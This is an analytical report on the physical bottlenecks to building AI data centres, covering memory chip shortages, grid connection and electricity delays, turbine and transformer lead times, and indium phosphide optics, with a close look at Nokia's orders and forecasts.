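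Memory prices collapsed soon after that groundbreaking, as they had many times before. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which high prices lead makers to overinvest, supply floods the market, prices crash and the makers pull back. Intel, Texas Instruments and IBM all left the DRAM business, and Qimonda of Germany and Elpida of Japan went bankrupt. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now control about 95% of production, according to another Fortune article (2026), and earn 87% of revenue, according to TrendForce. Android Authority writes that makers have deliberately avoided expanding quickly after gluts in 2018 and 2022.

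Their budgets still show some of that caution. SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, but the company planned to raise its spending on capacity by only about a third in 2026, to at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion). It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on an investment. Micron is expanding faster. It expects capital spending of about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, more than the roughly $20 billion it had planned for all of 2026. Most of the increase is for buildings, which will not produce memory for years.

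At the turn of 2026, the makers had announced these dates for their main new DRAM fabs:

| Fab | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X in Cheongju, South Korea | 2026 |
| SK Hynix, first fab in Yongin, South Korea | 2027 |
| Micron, first new fab in Idaho | Mid-2027 |
| Samsung, P5 in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| Micron, second new fab in Idaho | End of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 |

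The dates can move a little. MarketBeat (2025) reported that Micron had just brought the first Idaho fab forward to mid-2027. But a fab starts with few wafers and takes a year or more to fill with machines, so one that opens in mid-2027 adds little to that year's supply. Of the fabs in the table, only M15X is likely to make much difference to data centres that open in 2027.

Smaller makers ease the shortage somewhat. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved away from older types of DRAM, and Taiwanese companies have filled the gap. One of them, Nanya, increased its revenue by 59.9% in one quarter. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies sells memory for phones and PCs, but it also plans to convert about a fifth of its capacity to HBM.

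### When the shortage might end

In December 2025 the market research firm IDC thought that the shortage might last well into 2027, according to IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). Most later forecasts run longer:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, October 2026 | Shortage could last through 2030 |
| Micron, September 2026 | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, no end in sight |
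| TrendForce, late 2026 | Contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028 |
| Acer's chief executive, autumn 2026 | A shortage until 2030 is "impossible" |

Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Acer, which makes PCs, benefits when people expect the shortage to be short. TrendForce sells its data to both sides, so its forecast deserves more weight than the others. TrendForce expects cloud companies' demand to grow more slowly just as new fabs open.

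TrendForce's forecast also conflicts less with Micron's than it seems to, because TrendForce is forecasting prices. Jakobi reports that some observers think prices could drop by 50 to 75% if orders for AI servers decline. The contract price of DDR5 chips has risen about 5.5-fold since October 2025, so even a 50% drop in 2028 would leave it at nearly three times its earlier level.

Investors seem to doubt that the boom will last. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of its record results in October, but were still down just over half from their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that spending on AI will slow, partly because of bottlenecks in data centre construction. If a lack of power or slow construction delays data centres, their owners will need less memory, and the shortage will ease without new fabs.

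### Phones and computers

AI companies have obtained more memory mainly by outbidding everyone else. Memory's share of the cost of parts in a budget Android phone has risen from around 15% to as much as half, according to The Next Web. Phones that sold for $50 now cost $120 or more. IDC predicted that smartphone shipments would fall by 13% worldwide in 2026, the largest drop on record, and by over 20% in Africa and the Middle East. In India, sales of phones under $100 fell by 59% in the first quarter. Counterpoint found a 64% drop in the cheapest category in some markets in the second quarter, according to ChannelNews' *AI Memory Crunch Smashing Cheap Smartphone Sales* (2026).

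Larger companies are paying more for memory but can still get it. In February 2026, Apple agreed to pay Samsung twice the previous price for iPhone memory. Samsung's own phone division could not get a long-term contract from the company's memory division. For PC buyers in Germany, the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits cost about €490 in December 2026, up from around €67 for comparable kits before the crisis. Micron stopped selling memory to consumers.

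These losses show where data centres' extra memory came from. World memory shipments grew by about 4% in a year when Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips more than doubled. Better chips, which do more calculations with the same memory, explain some of the difference. Most of the rest must have come from memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, PCs and other products. Each further cut to those products' supply takes memory from buyers who need it more and will pay more to keep it.

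### Using less memory

AI developers can fit a model into less memory by storing its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality at 4 bits. A model answering a user also needs memory for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results computed from the conversation so far. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and developers can compress it or move rarely used parts to slower, cheaper flash storage.

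Many companies already do all this, so only further improvements would ease the shortage. They also tend to use the memory they save for larger models, longer conversations or more users per processor. Meanwhile, new hardware needs more memory. The Next Web expects that in 2027 Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers will need more low-power memory, the type found in phones, than Apple and Samsung's consumer divisions combined.

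Makers of other products are also cutting back on memory, and any they save becomes available to data centres. Günsch reports that Samsung shipped the Galaxy S26 phone with less memory than buyers expected, and that Microsoft is trying to reduce how much Windows 11 needs.

### How much building memory would allow in 2027 and 2028

If memory alone set the pace, the number of gigawatts completed each year, $C$, would grow by a factor of

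$$\frac{C_{t+1}}{C_t} = \frac{(1+g)\, s_{t+1}/s_t}{1+m}$$

where $g$ is the growth in the world's output of DRAM, $s$ is the share that goes to data centres, and $m$ is the growth in memory per gigawatt. Nobody publishes reliable forecasts for all three, so the scenarios below rest on assumptions. They start from data centres taking half of all DRAM in 2026, a round number in keeping with Jakobi's remark that they take up a large part of production.

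| Scenario | Output growth per year | Data centres' share, 2026 to 2028 | Growth in memory per GW | Building in 2027 (2026 = 1) | Building in 2028 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight supply | 5% | 50%, 55%, 60% | None | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Good supply | 20% | 50%, 60%, 70% | None | 1.44 | 2.02 |
| Good supply, hungrier servers | 20% | 50%, 60%, 70% | 15% a year | 1.25 | 1.52 |

On these assumptions, the industry would have enough memory to build about 15 to 45% more data centre capacity in 2027 than in 2026. The rate of building could double from its 2026 level in 2028 at the earliest, and only if fabs raised output quickly, other buyers gave up a lot of memory and servers needed no more memory than they do now. To double within one year, data centres would have to take 83% of the world's DRAM if output grew by 20%, or 95% if it grew by 5%, leaving very little for phone and PC makers.

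In December 2025 the memory maker Micron forecast that the market for HBM would grow by about 40% a year until 2028, a rate that doubles it in about two years. The forecast was in dollars and came before most of the price rise, so it is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

The largest uncertainty is the share of memory that data centres already take. If it was only 30% in 2026, it could double and still leave 40% of the world's memory for everyone else, and building could speed up much more than in the table. The IEA's satellite counts imply that the capacity added each year is doubling about every eleven months. If that continues through 2027, operators will have obtained far more memory than these scenarios allow, or found ways to manage with less, and memory will not have limited building as Hotard described.

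## Why is electricity scarce?

Electricity is scarce for data centres mainly because connecting a large site to the grid takes years longer than building it. Hotard said energy was in short supply but did not say which part of the electricity system he meant. A builder may have to wait for new power stations, high-voltage lines to carry their output, permission to connect, or equipment such as transformers and gas turbines.

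The wait for a grid connection causes the most delay. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, estimates that a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the grid infrastructure behind it takes five to 15. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has no shortage of energy and that the constraint is getting grid connections for new data centres and the power plants to supply them.

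A utility can have spare electricity for most of the year and still refuse a new customer, because its grid has to meet demand in the busiest hour. Suppose a substation can deliver 500 MW, and the homes and factories it serves use 420 MW on the hottest afternoon of summer but less than 300 MW nearly all the rest of the time. The substation could also supply a 200 MW data centre in almost every hour, but on that afternoon total demand would reach 620 MW. The utility would therefore have to enlarge the substation before it could promise the data centre power around the clock.

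### From application to power

A developer starts by applying to the local utility, the company that owns the wires. The application states where the site is, how much power it needs and how quickly its use will grow. The utility usually asks for a fee or deposit and some proof that the developer controls the land.

Engineers then simulate how the new load would affect the grid at the busiest hours, including cases where a major line or power station has failed, and list the equipment that would overload. Gillett describes the American process as an inflexible first-come, first-served queue, in which valuable projects wait behind less important ones. Engineers may have to repeat a study when a project further ahead in the queue withdraws, because they had assumed it would be there.

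The utility and the developer then agree who pays for the upgrades identified in the study, and the utility orders transformers and circuit breakers and builds them. A bigger substation may be enough, but a new transmission line takes far longer because it crosses many people's land and needs permits along the whole route.

Finally, the utility tests the equipment that cuts the power in a fault, connects the data centre and lets it draw more power in stages. A large campus can therefore wait years after it is connected for its full supply.

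The average American wait for power was four years in mid-2025, according to JLL, but waits vary widely by location. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the utility Dominion said in 2024 that sites needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished 48 MW data centres in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them. The utility expected to finish its upgrades in 2028.

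Power stations wait for connections too. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Gillett. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count of about 8,200 projects seeking a connection, with 2,061 GW of generation and storage. These figures cover power projects, though writers often quote them as if they described data centres. The delays still affect data centres indirectly, because a region that cannot connect new plants will eventually have no spare power for new customers.

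### How much of the queue is speculative

Some people in the industry think the power shortage is exaggerated, because developers file many applications for data centres they will never build. Applying costs little compared with the value of a place in the queue. A developer who wants one 500 MW site may apply in five places and keep whichever connection comes first, which puts 2.5 GW in the queues for 0.5 GW of real demand.

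Figures from Texas support this view. Nexithon Technologies reports that Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had 795 requests from large customers at the end of September 2026, including requests for 293 GW to supply data centres. The most power Oncor's system had ever carried was 33.3 GW, in August 2026. Developers are not about to build all 293 GW, since JLL expects the whole world to add about 100 GW of data centres between 2026 and 2030.

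Texas has begun to sort the serious requests from the rest. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, now classifies large customers before it studies them. Oncor put forward 45 GW, and ERCOT conditionally accepted all of it:

| ERCOT's classification of Oncor's large customers | GW |
|---|---|
| Base load, already energised | 10 |
| Base load, not yet energised | 14 |
| Studied load | 21 |

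An audit in December 2026 is meant to check whether the developers' statements were true, and customers who fail it will lose their classification.

This sorting removes most of the queue, but Oncor still has 35 GW of conditionally accepted requests, excluding the 10 GW that already has power. That is more than its record peak, which rose by 1.9 GW between 2025 and 2026. If the peak kept rising by the same amount each year, and data centres took all of the increase, Oncor would need about 18 years to serve the 35 GW. Even if half of it were rejected in the audit, the rest would take about nine years.

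Speculative applications make the size of a queue poor evidence of how much power data centres need, but they also delay serious developers. Engineers have to study them, utilities may plan upgrades for customers who never arrive, and each withdrawal can mean another round of studies for the projects behind it. A serious developer waits just as long whether the applicants ahead are serious or not.

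Builders' spending is better evidence than either. Companies pay heavily for their own turbines, fuel cells and batteries, which they would have little reason to do if the grid could supply them soon. The empty halls in Santa Clara are also hard to explain without a power shortage, since their owners had already paid for the buildings.

The sceptics' case is stronger for the whole industry than for single sites. SemiAnalysis's forecast of what hyperscalers would build in North America by the end of 2026 barely changed in six months, so power problems were evidently not disrupting the largest companies' plans. But those companies planned knowing how long a connection takes. They can finish on schedule and still have planned fewer sites than they would like, as Hotard says they have.

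### Demand forecasts and power stations

Gillett's claim that there is no energy shortage holds for most hours of the year but is becoming doubtful for the hours when demand is highest. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, including Virginia, pays power stations in advance to be available at peak times. In its auction of December 2025, for the year starting in June 2027, PJM bought about 6.6 GW less than its reliability standard required. The price hit the cap of about $333 per megawatt-day, compared with $29 for the year that began in June 2024.

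In January 2025, PJM forecast that its summer peak would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres causing 30 GW of that. Such forecasts rest partly on what developers tell utilities, so speculative projects can inflate them. The forecast affects how much PJM spends at auction, because it buys enough capacity to meet the demand it expects. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, roughly half the cost of three successive auctions, to data centres. Households and businesses in the region pay most of that through their bills, including for data centres that may never open.

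The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. The increase of 530 terawatt-hours equals a constant draw of about 60 GW. Data centres rarely run at their full rated power, so the new sites would need more capacity than that. At 60% average use, they would need about 100 GW, which is close to JLL's forecast. Gillett cites an older projection, by Epoch AI and an energy research institute, that AI computing alone would reach 100 GW in 2030 if growth continued at its 2025 rate.

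Even 945 terawatt-hours would be only about 3% of the world's electricity, but builders want a lot of it in a few places. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, is expected to draw 1.2 GW, as much as 313,000 median American family homes use at their peak, according to Gillett.

### Gas turbines and transformers

New power stations need turbines, and the leading maker has sold most of what it can produce this decade. A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator, and companies usually choose one when they want a lot of steady power within a few years. GE Vernova (2026), the American maker of turbines and grid equipment, told investors in July that it had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract. Of this, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were slot reservations, for which customers pay to hold a place in the production schedule.

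GE Vernova had just reached 20 GW of output a year, so its contracts amounted to nearly six years of production. It planned to raise output to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It expected that by the end of 2026 it would be mostly sold out through 2030 and would have sold more than half of its 2031 production.

GE Vernova's order book has kept growing since July. The company now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, nearly three times as much as at the start of 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). ServerNews also reports that the average price per kilowatt of new orders in 2026 would be almost 50% higher than in 2025. Some of the rise comes from a different mix of machines, as GE Vernova said it was selling more aeroderivatives, small turbines based on jet engines that cost more per kilowatt.

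Data centres account for about 20% of GE Vernova's turbine business. If that share applies to gigawatts, about 4 GW of the company's current yearly output goes to them. A site with its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% extra capacity, so 4 GW of turbines can run about 2.4 to 3.1 GW of data centres. At the planned output of 30 GW in 2030, the same share would run 3.5 to 4.6 GW.

The industry opened between 6 and 11 GW of data centres in 2025, so doubling that pace would take another 6 to 11 GW of power every year. GE Vernova's turbines for data centres could supply only part of this, though utilities will use some of the other 80% of its turbines to serve data centres through the grid. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries also make large turbines, and data centres could outbid other buyers for them, as they have done for memory. But a buyer who orders now without a reservation will usually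 have to wait until the 2030s for delivery.

Transformers are the other slow item. They raise the voltage at a power station so that electricity can travel far with little loss, and lower it again near the customer. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, each weighing hundreds of tonnes. American demand for the transformers that power stations use rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers by 116%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in pv magazine (2026). Estimates of the lead time vary:

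| Equipment | Lead time | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, US average | 128 weeks (2.5 years) | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Transformers for power stations, US average | 144 weeks (2.8 years) | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| High-capacity transformers, US | Up to 4 years | PwC, 2026 |
| Large transformers | About 5 years | Siemens Energy, 2026 |
| Switchgear, US average | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |

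Power Magazine gives the two transformer averages. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives the figure for switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that isolate part of a network), and Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Pre-close call summary* (2026) gives the five-year figure. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, since the longer ones are for the largest units and are more recent.

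These lead times help explain why the whole wait is so long. If a study takes 1.5 years and the utility orders a transformer only after the study, a delivery time of 2.5 to 5 years brings the total to between 4 and 6.5 years. Utilities can save much of that time by ordering transformers before they know which project will need them, but they risk paying for equipment that no customer wants.

Waiting times are unlikely to fall soon because manufacturers are still taking orders faster than they can fill them. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's grid equipment division took orders worth about 1.7 times its revenue, and its equipment backlog grew 69% from a year earlier to $41 billion. For Siemens Energy as a whole, the ratio was 1.57 and the backlog rose to €162 billion, according to tED magazine's *Siemens Energy achieves record orders, revenue, profitability*. Hitachi executives also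 report strong sales of grid equipment, but they are watching inflation and long delivery times, according to Martucci (2026), *Hitachi’s nuclear revenue rises as SMR delivery date approaches*.

Factories are expanding, but much more slowly than data centre budgets. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one common type of switchgear in 2025 and planned to ship 10,500 in 2026, 17% more, while the four largest hyperscalers are raising their spending by about 80%. Data centres can still get more equipment by taking a bigger share of what factories make. In the first half of 2026 they ordered over $5 billion of grid equipment from GE Vernova, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

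### How builders get round the wait

Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers have turned to flexible power use and to technologies they once thought too unwieldy. They can generate their own power, store it, use less at busy times or move to where the grid has spare power, even if that means spreading their computing over several sites.

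On-site gas is the most common way to get a large site running early. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began installing turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, because the grid could not supply its Colossus data centre in time. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines with a combined 247 MW. By then xAI had been running turbines there for about a year, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, had counted 35 on the site. The charity estimated that they could emit up to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year in a part of the city where the air was already polluted.

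The permitted turbines would also emit about 1.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran constantly at full power and emitted half a tonne per megawatt-hour, which is typical of small gas turbines. The company later put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where, according to a ServerNews headline, it faces new litigation over the turbines and a possible $6.1 million fine over data centre construction.

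Batteries can bring a connection forward when the grid lacks capacity for only a few hours at a time. In October 2025 the data centre company Aligned and the energy company Calibrant announced a 31 MW battery for a campus in the Pacific Northwest, able to deliver that power for two hours. The campus draws on the battery when the grid is busy, so the utility can connect the campus years before finishing the upgrades that the full load would need. A battery produces no smoke, but it only stores electricity, so it cannot carry a campus through a heatwave that strains the grid for ten hours a day. The campus also has to recharge the battery, and uses slightly more electricity overall because some is lost in storage.

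A data centre can achieve the same effect without a battery by doing less work at peak hours. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia processors by 25% for three hours on a hot day by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait and leaving urgent ones alone. The test showed that the method works, but the processors together drew well under a megawatt, so it is little evidence of whether the operator of a gigawatt campus would agree to do the same.

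Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take 76 GW of new load from large sites without new power stations if those sites agreed to give up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use at the busiest times. That equals about 22 hours at full power (8,760 × 0.0025), spread as partial cuts over more hours. The calculation leaves out the limits of individual transmission lines, so the true figure is lower, perhaps much lower in crowded places such as Northern Virginia.

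Owners dislike power cuts because they leave expensive processors idle, but opening even a few months earlier more than makes up for losing 0.25% of a year's computing. The main obstacle is that most utilities have no rules for offering a faster connection to customers who accept cuts. Gillett similarly complains that power plants get no credit for being willing to cover their own needs for short periods. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off new large customers in an emergency, but it does not promise them an earlier connection in return.

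Some builders try to avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by taking electricity directly from a power station. In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with plans for up to 960 MW. Two utilities objected that the campus would still rely on the public grid without paying its share, and estimated that other customers might have to cover up to $140 million a year. The federal energy regulator rejected an expansion of the arrangement in November 2024. In June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, signed a new contract for 1,920 MW that sends the power over the grid, so Amazon pays to use it.

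Electricity that Amazon buys from an existing nuclear plant is no longer available to whoever used it before. Building near spare power speeds up one data centre, but it adds to the industry's total power supply only where the plant has output that nobody else can use, such as wind power in West Texas that transmission lines cannot carry elsewhere.

These methods make the electricity limit easier to get around than the memory limit. A company with enough money can usually power a site within two or three years, at a higher cost and often with more pollution, but a new memory fab takes longer than that no matter how much a company spends. However, the methods depend on turbines, batteries and suitable sites, which run short as more companies use them.

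### Is Europe a warning?

Hotard has also argued that Europe could lose business by building too slowly. "Europe doesn't have the infrastructure," he told Reuters in an interview published on 23 April 2026, adding that he was not sure investment was moving fast enough (Lo Nostro and Olenska). If Europe does not build, he said, the business and the developers will move to where the infrastructure is, which for now means China and the United States.

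In the interview, Hotard spoke of investment, data centre capacity and connectivity. Nokia sells connectivity, so he was partly asking Europe to buy more of what his company makes. Later accounts can make it seem that he blamed energy and regulation, but the phrase "regulatory and energy constraints" was Reuters's own. Reuters also added Amazon's complaint in February about long delays to grid connections in Europe, though the article named no delayed Amazon project.

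Data on grid connections support the view that Europe is slower. The energy think tank Ember found in *Grids for data centres* (2025) that new sites in the main European markets of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average for a connection, and some wait up to 13. The American average is about four years. Waits reach seven years in Northern Virginia, which is as crowded as the European hubs, so the gap between the busiest places is smaller than the averages suggest.

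Dublin is the extreme case. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, compared with about 3% in the European Union, and the Irish grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Ireland's regulator has since agreed to let them connect if they provide enough of their own generation or storage to match their demand. The policy thus requires on-site power, which American developers choose to save time.

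Europe's connection queues also include speculative projects. In Great Britain, where peak demand is about 45 GW, requests for connections from large users rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the energy regulator Ofgem. As in Texas, most of those projects will never be built, and they slow down the rest.

Public money cannot explain much of the difference, because the American hyperscalers are spending their own money and Europe has no companies with budgets on that scale. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it wanted a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By October 2026 Europe's AI programme had about €1 billion of public money committed, according to Dina. At the cost of Amazon's campus in Indiana, roughly $32 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than 40 MW.

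Hotard is right that Europe has less infrastructure and slower grid connections, but the comparison does not show that electricity alone holds Europe back. Even if European grids could connect every site tomorrow, someone would still have to pay for the buildings and chips, most likely the same American companies. Those companies would also need the same scarce memory, so faster grid connections in Europe might change where they build more than how much.

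## Is Nokia's own equipment in short supply?

Hotard says it is. On 22 October 2026 he told reporters that demand exceeded supply in the two Nokia businesses that benefit most from AI, as Ojanperä reported in *Nokian Hotard*. These are Optical Networks, which makes fibre-optic equipment, and IP Networks, which makes routers and switches. On the podcast Hotard had named only shortages of memory and energy, which other companies supply, whereas he can see this shortage in Nokia's own order book.

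Nokia's optical equipment needs chips made of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that Nokia processes in its own chip factories. Its routers and switches rely mostly on silicon chips that Nokia buys, including memory chips, which have become expensive. Ojanperä reports that semiconductor supply is also limiting Nokia's growth.

### How data travels by light

Servers work with electrical signals, and copper cable is the cheapest way to carry them. But the signal fades along the cable, and it fades sooner at higher data rates. At the speeds of current AI servers, copper works for a few metres at most, which is enough to connect equipment within a rack or between neighbouring racks. Over longer distances, an optical transceiver turns the signal into light.

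Inside the transceiver, a laser produces a steady beam of infrared light, and a modulator dims and brightens it in step with the data. Most transceivers now use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. The light travels through a glass fibre to a receiver, where a photodiode turns it into an electric current and a processor recovers the bits. An 800-gigabit transceiver typically has eight channels, each carrying 100 gigabits per second. Every link needs a transceiver at each end.

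Long fibres lose most of the light. Glass absorbs and scatters about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so the fraction of light left after $L$ kilometres is

$$\frac{P(L)}{P(0)} = 10^{-0.02L}$$

About 91% of the light is left after 2 km, but only 1% after 100 km, so operators install amplifiers on long routes. In these, "pump" lasers add energy to the passing light. Links between data centres also use coherent optics. The modulator changes the phase and polarisation of the light wave as well as its brightness, and the receiver compares the incoming wave with light from its own laser, so each beam can carry much more data. By October, customers had chosen Nokia's 800-gigabit coherent modules for 29 designs, according to Ojanperä.

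### Why these lasers need indium phosphide

The wavelength of a semiconductor laser depends on how much energy an electron gives up when it emits light. If that energy is $E$ electronvolts, the wavelength in micrometres is

$$\lambda \approx \frac{1.24}{E}$$

Glass fibre is most transparent at a wavelength of about 1.55 micrometres, and pulses spread least at about 1.31, so engineers need materials whose electrons release about 0.80 or 0.95 electronvolts as light. Alloys of indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus can do either. They grow in nearly flawless layers on a wafer of indium phosphide because their atoms can have the same spacing as the wafer's. Silicon is far cheaper, but its electrons release nearly all of their energy as heat instead of light.

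Engineers can make the modulators out of silicon and use one laser to feed several of them. These designs use less indium phosphide per gigabit, but the laser is still made of indium phosphide. Indium phosphide remained a niche material for decades, according to TechInsights' *Is Indium Phosphide the Semiconductor of the Future?* (2026), so the industry had little capacity when AI companies began to order in bulk.

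### Why output is hard to raise

The supply difficulties begin with indium, which refiners obtain mainly as a by-product of zinc. A higher indium price therefore gives them little reason to process more zinc. China refines about 70% of the world's indium and has tightened export controls on indium and indium phosphide since 2025, according to TrendForce (2026).

Growing the crystals is also hard. Indium phosphide melts at about 1,060°C, and manufacturers have to keep the melt at roughly 27 times atmospheric pressure to stop the phosphorus escaping as vapour. The crystals are brittle, and defects spread easily through them. The largest indium phosphide wafers in volume production are 150 millimetres across and have a quarter of the area of the 300-millimetre wafers used for DRAM. Many older production lines use wafers of 75 or 100 millimetres. A fab that moves from 100 to 150 millimetres gets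 2.25 times the area from each wafer, provided it can buy the larger ones.

The chipmaker then grows the laser's layers, some only a few nanometres thick, in a machine where hot gases react on the wafer's surface. A small error in the gas mixture changes the wavelength and can ruin the lasers on that part of the wafer. Nokia's optical chips are photonic integrated circuits, which combine many such components, so one bad component can spoil a whole chip. Better control of these steps can increase output a lot. If engineers raise the share of working chips from 50% to 65%, the fab ships 30% more chips from the same wafers.

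Few companies make the wafers. According to the newsletter writer thesynthesisai, in *The Filament*, the second-largest maker, the American company AXT, manufactures in China through a subsidiary, and delays to Chinese export permits held back its revenue in late 2025. Metalnomist's *Indium Phosphide Exports Become China's New Chokepoint* (2026) reports that the price of a 150-millimetre wafer has risen by 250% since the controls began, to about $5,000.

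Laser makers can easily afford that price. If each laser takes up half a square millimetre, a wafer holds about 35,000 of them. Even if only half work, the wafer costs less than 30 cents per working laser. A missing export permit is the more serious problem, because a laser maker cannot produce anything without wafers.

### Why AI needs more links

Developers connect the processors in a cluster through layers of switches. If every processor is to reach every other at full speed, each layer needs as many links as there are processors. Switches with $k$ ports can connect $k^2/2$ processors in two layers, or $k^3/4$ in three. With 64 ports, the numbers are:

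| Layers of switches | Processors | Links | Transceivers, if every link is optical | Transceivers per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 196,608 | 393,216 | 6 |

The larger cluster has 32 times as many processors but needs 48 times as many transceivers. Real clusters need fewer, because developers use copper for the shortest links and often leave out some of the links between switches to save money. But larger clusters tend to need more optics per processor, and so per gigawatt. Faster transceivers also contain more indium phosphide, according to TrendForce. Suppliers therefore have to increase output faster than data centre capacity grows.

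Scarce power adds to the demand by pushing companies to spread clusters over several sites. Suppose two sites train a trillion-parameter model together, and after each step one sends the other an update of 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 trillion bits. Twenty 800-gigabit links would carry the update in one second. Two links would take ten seconds, and many of the processors might sit idle during that time.

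Hotard talks about this kind of demand most. When Nokia published its October results, he said AI infrastructure was becoming "larger, more distributed and hyperconnected", according to Xinhua. In July he told investors that growth was coming mainly from AI and cloud customers, particularly from links between data centres, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia bets on AI supercycle as demand drives strong second quarter* (2026).

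The power shortage thus partly causes the shortage of long-range optics. If grid connections became easy to get, companies could build more of their capacity on single campuses, and each gigawatt would need fewer long links. They would still need as many short links inside the data centres, or more if the campuses became larger.

### Nokia's orders and its forecast for 2027

Nokia's sales to AI and cloud customers have grown faster each quarter in 2026. They rose by 49% in the first quarter, according to Nokia (2026), and by 105% in the second. Nokia (2026) reported in October that they rose by 123% in the third quarter, and that new orders from these customers rose by 118% to €1.5 billion.

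These customers placed €2.8 billion of orders in the second quarter, more than six times the €446 million that Nokia sold them in the same period. Hotard expected about half of the orders to become revenue within twelve months. That is about €350 million a quarter, less than Nokia was already selling them, so growth also depends on orders from other quarters.

The other €1.4 billion will become revenue after the middle of 2027. Some of those customers may be waiting for Nokia's factories, but a company whose building opens in 2028 doesn't need the equipment in 2026. New orders fell by almost half between the second and third quarters. This is weak evidence of cooling demand, because large contracts arrive unevenly and third-quarter orders were more than twice sales to AI and cloud customers, assuming those customers accounted for about 12% of Nokia's revenue. Orders placed during a shortage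 may also overstate demand.

Nokia forecasts that its optical and IP businesses together will grow by 25 to 30% in 2027. At that rate, they would take about three years to double. In the latest quarter, optical sales grew by 18% and IP sales by 43%, which averages about 29% when weighted by the size of the two businesses, so the forecast implies little or no acceleration.

Hotard's claim about doubling concerned AI data centres, however, and these two businesses also sell to telephone companies, whose spending grows slowly. If $s$ is the share of their sales that goes to AI and cloud customers, $g$ is total growth and $g_o$ is growth in sales to everyone else, then sales to AI and cloud customers grow by

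$$g_{AI} = \frac{g - (1-s)\,g_o}{s}$$

Nokia does not state $s$ in its forecast. In the second quarter the two businesses had sales of €868 million and €679 million, according to TelecomTV's *Nokia’s Q2 profit bump helped by AI and cloud customers*. If they made all €446 million of Nokia's AI and cloud sales, $s$ was 29%. It was probably higher by the third quarter, so the table also includes 40%. The table assumes that sales to other customers grow by 4%, as Nokia's sales to telecommunication providers did in the second quarter.

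| AI and cloud share of 2026 sales | AI growth needed for 25% overall | AI growth needed for 30% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 77% | 94% |
| 40% | 57% | 69% |

On these assumptions, Nokia's sales to AI and cloud customers will grow by more than half in 2027 but will not double. They more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though Nokia could not meet all the demand. Growing that fast is easier from a small base, and Nokia may have taken sales from competitors, so the industry's supply of optics may not have grown as fast.

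The forecast is for revenue, so it also depends on prices. It covers only what Nokia expects to deliver, and its factories limit how much that can be. A forecast of 25 to 30% is therefore not evidence for Hotard's belief that customers want twice as much, though he may be right.

### Nokia's new factories

Nokia is expanding most stages of optical chip production. It bought much of its capacity in February 2025 with Infinera, an American optical equipment maker that had an indium phosphide fab in California and a packaging plant in Pennsylvania. The dates below come mainly from Semiconductor Today's *Nokia acquires NXP’s fab in Chandler, Arizona*:

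| Date | Expansion |
|---|---|
| From the third quarter of 2026 | Pennsylvania begins a tenfold expansion of chip testing and packaging |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | The second San Jose fab, Fab 2, begins to increase production |
| From early 2027 | Nokia leases part of NXP's fab in Chandler, Arizona |
| Throughout 2027 | Aixtron delivers machines for growing indium phosphide layers |
| First quarter of 2029 | Nokia expects to complete its purchase of the Arizona site |

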